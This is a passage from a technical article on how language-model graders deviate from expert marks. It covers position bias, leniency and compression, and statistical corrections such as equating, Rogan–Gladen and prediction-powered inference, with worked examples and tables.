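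Despite these changes, most models' distributions of marks stayed similar, so many of the increases and decreases must have cancelled out. The marks each model gave most often also stayed the same. DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the responses, and GPT-4o gave 4s most often. The average gap could therefore look stable under different labels even though many students got different marks.

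The position of each option in the rubric can have a more systematic effect. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models the same works with the five marks in ten different orders, so that each mark appeared twice in every position. A grader with no positional preference would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B preferred the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B chose all five positions at close to equal rates.

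A grader's preference for the last option could look like leniency. If the rubric runs from 1 to 5, the grader will give too many 5s, and if the rubric is reversed, it will look severe. A researcher can check for this by comparing the average gap between the model's grades and the human grades under the two orders.

A scale with more points doesn't necessarily reduce the position preference. For five of the six models, the preference was weakest on a three- or five-point scale and stronger on scales with two or nine points. When a prompt asked for marks on several criteria at once, changing the order of the criteria moved the average mark on one criterion by up to 0.80 points out of 5.

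Averaging scores over several random orders reduces these effects. Averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement in correlation with human ratings that ten orders gave, and five gave about 85%. The improvement was largest for models with a strong position preference.

Reordering can also change which answer scores highest. When Xu and colleagues replaced scores from the usual order with averages over ten orders, the top-scoring answer of four changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may break ties rather than reverse rankings, because averages can fall between whole marks.

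### Averaging marks by their probability

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or number. A grader that is about to write a mark therefore has a probability for each one, but the usual method keeps only the likeliest. The alternative is to average the marks, weighted by their probabilities:

score = sum of (mark × probability of that mark)

Suppose a model has these probabilities for two essays:

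| | 6 | 7 | 8 | Likeliest mark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Essay 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 7 | 7.4 |

Both essays get a 7 under the usual method, but the probability-weighted average gives Essay 2 a slightly higher score. This breaks the tie without removing leniency or compression. If experts gave the essays 4 and 6, the averages would still be too high and too close together. Averaging can even narrow the range of scores, because an essay with a 70% chance of a 9 and a 30% chance of an 8 gets 8.7 instead of 9.

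Wang and colleagues found that in 92 of 120 comparisons, the average mark identified the better answer more often than the most likely mark did. When the models scored answers without first writing an explanation, using the average raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the gain came from ties. When GPT-4o's most likely marks for two answers were equal, the averages favoured the better answer 72% of the time.

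When Wang and colleagues replaced a nine-point scale with a 99-point one, GPT-4o's share of ties rose from 17% to 20%, presumably because it gave the same few scores repeatedly. Rounding the average to the nearest of the 99 marks, however, left only 3% of pairs tied.

Asking for an explanation first usually makes the model more certain of one mark, so averaging over the possible marks makes less difference. It reduced the typical spread of GPT-4o's probabilities on RewardBench from 10.3% of the scale to 3.9%. For Llama 3.1 8B, averaging raised accuracy by 3.1 points with an explanation and 7.1 without. These older models wrote short explanations, so the result may not apply to current models that reason at length.

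Some commercial services don't reveal the probabilities, but running the grader several times with some randomness and averaging the marks gives an approximation. In the study by Xu and colleagues, this raised Qwen3.5 9B's correlation with human ratings of stories from 0.22 to 0.31 but didn't change its position preference.

### Contrastive decoding

Averaging still includes a model's preference for particular marks. Contrastive decoding tries to subtract that preference, using a smaller model from the same family. The smaller model often favours the same marks but is worse at judging quality. For each possible mark, the method calculates

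adjusted score = log(large model's probability) − λ × log(small model's probability)

and chooses the mark with the highest result. The number λ controls how much of the small model's preference to subtract.

Suppose the large model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a score of 2 and 0.4 to a score of 3, while the small model assigns 0.7 to the 2 and 0.2 to the 3. The large model alone would choose 2. With λ at 0.5, the adjusted scores are about −0.51 for the 2 and −0.11 for the 3, so the method chooses 3. The small model's strong preference for 2 suggests that some of the large model's preference for 2 came from a general bias toward that score.

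Fujinuma tested the method on the renumbered five-point scales. The table shows Spearman correlations with human scores for coherence. The assistant had 3 billion parameters for Qwen and 1 billion for Llama.

| Scale | Qwen2.5 14B alone | With assistant | Llama 3.1 8B alone | With assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.452 | 0.458 | 0.384 | 0.363 |
| 1–5 | 0.468 | 0.470 | 0.309 | 0.390 |
| 2–6 | 0.313 | 0.426 | 0.257 | 0.337 |
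| 3–7 | 0.336 | 0.398 | 0.426 | 0.408 |
| Average | 0.392 | 0.438 | 0.344 | 0.375 |

The method helped most on the scales whose numbering had made grading worst. On the 2–6 scale, it also spread out the skewed scores and brought their distribution closer to that of the human scores. It barely changed Qwen's results on the ordinary 1–5 scale and made Llama's slightly worse on two of the four scales.

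Subtracting a larger assistant's predictions can remove good judgement as well as bias. With a 7-billion-parameter assistant, Qwen's correlation on the 1–5 scale fell to 0.282. The method also still needs human grades, because Fujinuma chose the settings using human scores for a tenth of the articles. The study measured correlation rather than the average signed gap, so it doesn't show whether contrastive decoding makes a lenient grader less lenient.

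## Correcting scores with a sample of expert grades

Researchers can use an anchor sample, a set of works that both experts and the model have graded, to correct the model's scores as well as to measure their leniency. Some corrections change every score. Others change only a summary, such as the average score or the share of works that pass, so they can't show which individual scores were wrong.

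### Three ways to adjust a mark

The simplest correction subtracts the average gap on the anchors from every score:

corrected score = score − average gap

Subtracting the average gap between a grader's scores and the experts' removes leniency or severity but leaves compression unchanged. In the four-work example, Grader B gave 6.25, 6.75, 7.25 and 7.75 to works that experts graded 2, 4, 6 and 8. Subtracting its average gap of 2 produces Grader C's scores, which are right on average but still too close together.

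Linear equating matches both the mean and the spread of the scores to the experts':

corrected score = expert mean + (expert SD / score SD) × (score − score mean)

SD is the standard deviation among the anchors. For Grader B, the expert SD is four times the score SD, so a score of 6.25 becomes 5 + 4 × (6.25 − 7), which is 2. The other three marks also come out exactly right.

Linear equating stretches the whole scale by the same factor, which doesn't work well if the model compresses one part of the scale more than another. If a grader gave the four works 6, 7, 7.2 and 7.3, linear equating would turn these into about 1.2, 5.5, 6.4 and 6.8. Equipercentile equating matches ranks instead:

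corrected score = the expert grade with the same percentile rank among the anchors

The lowest of the four scores becomes a 2, the next a 4, and so on. This method can correct uneven compression, but it needs more anchors because the adjustment at each score depends on the few anchors near it.

None of the three methods can correct disagreement about individual works, because they all keep the works in the model's order. If a grader gave the four works 4, 8, 2 and 6, every score would be wrong, but the mean, spread and set of marks would be right, so all three methods would leave the scores unchanged.

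Including anchors in the prompt may have the same limitation. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five models marked physics essays too low without anchors. Adding anchors brought the marks closer to the human scale, but the models' rank correlations with the average human mark were still between −0.02 and 0.11. These low correlations may not be due to the models, because the human markers' correlation with each other averaged only 0.05.

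### Correcting the Brazilian essay marks

Sunkavalli tested all three corrections on the Portuguese essays in his audit, as an exploratory addition to the pre-registered study. He estimated each grader's correction from randomly chosen anchors, measured the error on 400 other essays, and repeated this 200 times. The table shows the root-mean-square error on the 1,000-point scale, averaged over the twelve graders.

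| Correction | Anchors | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 191 |
| Subtracting the average gap | 10 | 167 |
| Subtracting the average gap | 30 | 162 |
| Subtracting the average gap | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile equating | 100 | 178 |

Ten anchors achieved most of the possible improvement from subtracting the gap. A simple formula explains why:

error after correction = s × √(1 + 1/n)

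Here, s is the standard deviation of the gaps and n is the number of anchors. If s is 159.5 points, the formula reproduces all three of the audit's figures. The model's and expert's grades for a single essay differ so much that a small error in the correction adds little to the difference.

Ten anchors are far too few to correct the average of a whole year group. Individual disagreements cancel out in that average, but the error in the correction remains. The margin of error on the average is about 99 points with 10 anchors and 31 points with 100.

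Even the lowest error in the table is large. The human marks had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human mark would produce an error of about 180. The uncorrected graders had larger errors than that, and the error with linear equating was only 14% smaller. Some of the remaining error comes from the human marks, since each essay had only one.

The paper doesn't give a formula for its linear equating, but the result suggests that it used regression, which multiplies the stretch by the correlation between the scores and the grades:

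corrected score = expert mean + correlation × (expert SD / score SD) × (score − score mean)

With a human SD of 180 and the graders' average correlation of 0.515, the expected errors are

- matching the mean and spread: 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)) ≈ 177
- regression: 180 × √(1 − 0.515²) ≈ 154

The first figure is very close to the audit's result for equipercentile equating, which also restores the full spread, and the second matches its result for linear equating. Sunkavalli attributes the poor equipercentile result to overfitting. But the calculation suggests that equipercentile equating would have done almost as badly with unlimited anchors, because stretching the scores also stretches their errors.

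Regression is better if each mark should be as close as possible to the expert's, because it produces the smallest typical error. But it pulls every mark towards the average, so few works get very high or very low marks. Equating is therefore better if the right number of works has to pass.

The pass/fail results show the same trade-off. With a pass mark of 600, the severe grader Nova Lite produced these errors, as a share of all essays:

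| Correction, with 100 anchors | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1% |
| Subtracting the average gap | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile equating | 14% | 14% |

Equipercentile equating made slightly more errors than the other two corrections, but its errors cancelled out, so the overall pass rate was right. After each correction, at least a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the graders is fit to decide on its own who passes.

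### Correcting a pass rate

If the model gives only pass/fail verdicts, the correction reverses the straight-line formula for a grader's pass rate, whose slope is Youden's index, J. Solving that formula for the true share of good work gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true share = (reported pass rate + true negative rate − 1) / J

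For example, a grader with a true positive rate of 0.96 and a true negative rate of 0.25 has a J of 0.21. If it passes 85.5% of a batch, the estimated share of good work is (0.855 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21, or 50%.

That estimate is sensitive to errors in the true negative rate. If the rate is really 0.30 rather than 0.25, J is 0.26 and the estimate becomes 0.155 / 0.26, or 0.60. The 5-point error shifts the estimate by 10 points because dividing by a small J magnifies errors. Errors of that size are common. With 100 bad works among the anchors, the margin of error on a true negative rate of 0.25 is more than 8 points.

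Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Without their adjustments for small samples, it is

margin = (1.96 / J) × √(A + B + C)

- A = reported pass rate × (1 − reported pass rate) / number of works the model graded
- B = (1 − true share)² × true negative rate × (1 − true negative rate) / number of bad anchors
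- C = true share² × true positive rate × (1 − true positive rate) / number of good anchors

In their simulations, the true negative rate was 0.7 and the true positive rate 0.9. The adjusted 95% intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did.

A valid interval can still be too wide to be useful. For the grader with a J of 0.21, 100 good and 100 bad anchors give a margin of about 22 points, even if the model grades an unlimited number of works. Using only expert grades of 200 randomly chosen works would give a margin of 7 points.

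Lee and colleagues work out when using the model makes the corrected pass rate more precise than an estimate from the same number of expert verdicts alone. If half of the work is good and the grader's two rates are equal, both have to be above about 85%. None of the seven graders they tested met this condition on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers, but GPT-4.1 mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

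### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the experts' average on the anchors and uses the model only to adjust it:

estimate = expert mean on anchors + λ × (model's mean on all works − model's mean on anchors)

Suppose a model grades 1,000 essays and experts grade a random 50 of them as anchors. The experts' average is 6.0, while the model's is 7.2 on the anchors and 7.0 on all the essays. The model's marks suggest that the anchors are slightly better than the rest, so with λ at 1 the estimate of the experts' average for all the essays is 6.0 − 0.2, or 5.8. The model's leniency doesn't matter, because it raises both of the model's averages equally. The model's average on the anchors is 1.2 above the experts', and subtracting that from 7.0 also gives 5.8.

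The number λ controls how much the estimate relies on the model. A version called PPI++ sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. This value is the slope from regressing expert grades on the model's scores. It is close to zero for a grader whose scores are only weakly related to quality, and it can be above 1 for a grader whose scores span too narrow a range. A poor grader therefore does little harm, because the estimate stays close to the experts' average.

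Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the benefit as an effective number of expert grades:

effective number = anchors / (1 − r² × (1 − anchors / all works))

Here, r is the correlation between the model's scores and the expert grades. If experts grade 50 of 1,000 essays and r is 0.9, combining their grades with the model's scores is as informative as having about 217 expert grades alone. If r is 0.52, which is typical of Sunkavalli's graders, the equivalent is only about 67. Arawjo advises aiming for an r² of at least 0.4 and not using the grader if r² is below 0.2. Sunkavalli's graders fall between those limits, with an r² of 0.22 to 0.31.

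The same formula shows how many expert grades to pay for. With an r² of 0.4 and a very large batch, 120 anchors give as precise an estimate as 200 expert grades without a model. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also gives a method for calculating this number. It argues that model ratings may be able to replace human ones when the stakes are low and the quality being measured is well defined, but that expert ratings should remain the standard in areas such as safety and mental health.

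Good agreement with experts doesn't remove the need for a correction. Arawjo simulated studies in which a biased grader compared equal groups. On rating scales, false positives were most common when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because such a grader has little random error, so even a small bias towards one group looks statistically significant. For pass/fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 the false-positive rate could still be about 37%, compared with the intended 5%.

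### Choosing between the two estimators

The table compares the methods on a batch in which half of the work is good. There are 200 randomly chosen anchors and a very large number of works that only the model has graded. The second grader correctly grades 95% of good work and 95% of bad work.

| Method | Margin of error, J = 0.21 | Margin of error, J = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert verdicts on the anchors alone | 6.9 points | 6.9 points |
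| Rogan–Gladen | 22.2 points | 3.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 7.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 6.6 points | 3.0 points |

Every correction more than halves the margin of error with the accurate grader, but when the grader is the lenient one, even the best method barely improves on using the expert grades alone.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the three corrections always rank in this order in large samples, provided the anchors are a random sample of the batch. In their simulations, Rogan–Gladen was also noticeably biased when only about 20 works had human labels.

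They then tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two answers people had preferred. About 10% of the votes in each comparison, or 41 to 49 votes, served as anchors. The graders were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. Rogan–Gladen gave 90% intervals for a model's win rate that were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, covering most of the range from 0 to 1, while PPI++ gave intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide.

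That makes PPI++ clearly better than Rogan–Gladen, but not clearly better than using the human votes alone. By the usual formula, those 41 to 49 votes would give intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The paper doesn't make this comparison, and nothing in its results suggests that the model graders made the estimates more precise.

Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased when the share of good work differs between the anchors and the new batch, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. Suppose 90% of the anchors are good but only 50% of the new work is. The lenient grader passes 93.9% of the anchors and 85.5% of the new batch. Prediction-powered inference with λ at 1 gives 0.90 + (0.855 − 0.939), or about 0.82. With the λ that works best on the anchors, about 0.33, it gives 0.87. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct answer of 0.50.

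Estimating a grader's error rates once and reusing them for every new AI system can give badly wrong results, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two graders judged the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions, without seeing the final answers. Fiedler could check every verdict against the answer key. On biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimates of that difference in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

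| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's anchors used for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate anchors | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate anchors | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Reusing Qwen's anchors for Gemma made the error much worse and gave false confidence that Qwen was the better system. The graders judged Qwen's reasoning much more accurately than Gemma's. Mistral Large, for example, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen and only 0.09 on Gemma. Qwen's error rates were therefore wrong for Gemma, and dividing by a small J magnified the resulting error.

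PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. Chance may partly explain the error, because with graders this weak the estimate relies almost entirely on the anchors, and Fiedler split the questions into anchors and test questions only once.

Fiedler suggests measuring J separately for each system before sharing anchors. A clear difference means sharing is unsafe, but the absence of one doesn't prove that it is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, and the two systems were almost equally accurate. Sharing anchors still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other, and neither lead's interval included zero.

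Using another system's anchors with PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler proves that λ would then have to equal 1/J for the estimate to be unbiased, which turns the method into Rogan–Gladen. In the example with 90% good anchors, the estimate is again 0.90 + (0.855 − 0.939) / 0.21 = 0.50.

PPI++ is therefore the better choice whenever experts can grade a random sample from each batch or system. Rogan–Gladen is worth considering when they can't, but only if J is high and there is good evidence that the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new work.

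### Keeping a correction valid

The first step is choosing the anchors. Arawjo recommends selecting at least 30 works at random for each system or group, or 15 at the very least. Standard prediction-powered inference requires a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer versions that use those results to help choose which works people judge next.

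If the sample needs extra weak works, they should come from weaker students or systems rather than from the works that the model failed. Suppose a grader with a true negative rate of 0.25 marks 1,000 works, of which 900 are good, and fails 61 of them. Experts check those 61 and a random 61 of the works it passed. They will find about 30 bad works, of which the model failed 25, so its estimated true negative rate will be about 0.84. Weighting the two groups by their true sizes corrects this, but the estimate then depends heavily on the five or so bad works found in the sample of passed works.

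Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the anchors between good and bad work. It assumes that both of the grader's rates are close to 1, so it works poorly for very lenient graders. For the grader with a J of 0.21 and a batch that is half good, the rule gives about 0.7 bad anchors for each good one, but the ratio that minimises the margin of error is about 2.2.

The next step is to finish the prompt before using the anchors. If someone rewords the prompt after seeing where the model and the experts disagree, the model will probably agree with the experts more on those anchors than on new work, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo recommends using a completely separate set of graded works to develop the prompt.

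The model version should then stay fixed, preferably by using a dated version name, since a provider may change the model behind a general name. Providers also retire old versions, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 during Sunkavalli's study, so a dated name only delays the problem.

After an update, the new version of the model should grade the same anchors. This requires no new expert grades. Comparing the old and new marks on each anchor shows whether the model's severity has changed, and comparing the new marks with the existing expert grades gives the new correction.

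Sunkavalli found that 20 anchors were enough to catch four of his five version changes, each with a probability of at least 86%. The fifth, a shift of only 19 points, needed about 100 anchors for near-certain detection. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift, the number needed is roughly

anchors = 8 × (SD of the changes in marks / shift)²

In the audit, the standard deviation of the changes ranged from 47 to 104 points. With a standard deviation of 47, detecting a 19-point shift takes about 50 anchors. Monitoring quadratic weighted kappa instead was less sensitive. With 20 anchors, it detected the largest shift, 133 points, only 77% of the time.

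On average, correcting each version separately with 100 anchors removed almost all of that 133-point shift. Any single correction would still be off, usually by no more than 13 points.

Even if the average gap stays the same, a new version of the grader could give marks in a narrower range or disagree with the experts about different works. The spread of the marks and their correlation with the expert grades are therefore also worth checking.

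Old anchors can reveal a change in the grading model but not in the work being graded. A new essay question, a stronger group of students or an AI system with a different writing style can change the gap between model and expert grades even if the grading model stays the same. Each of these changes requires new expert grades on a random sample of the new work.
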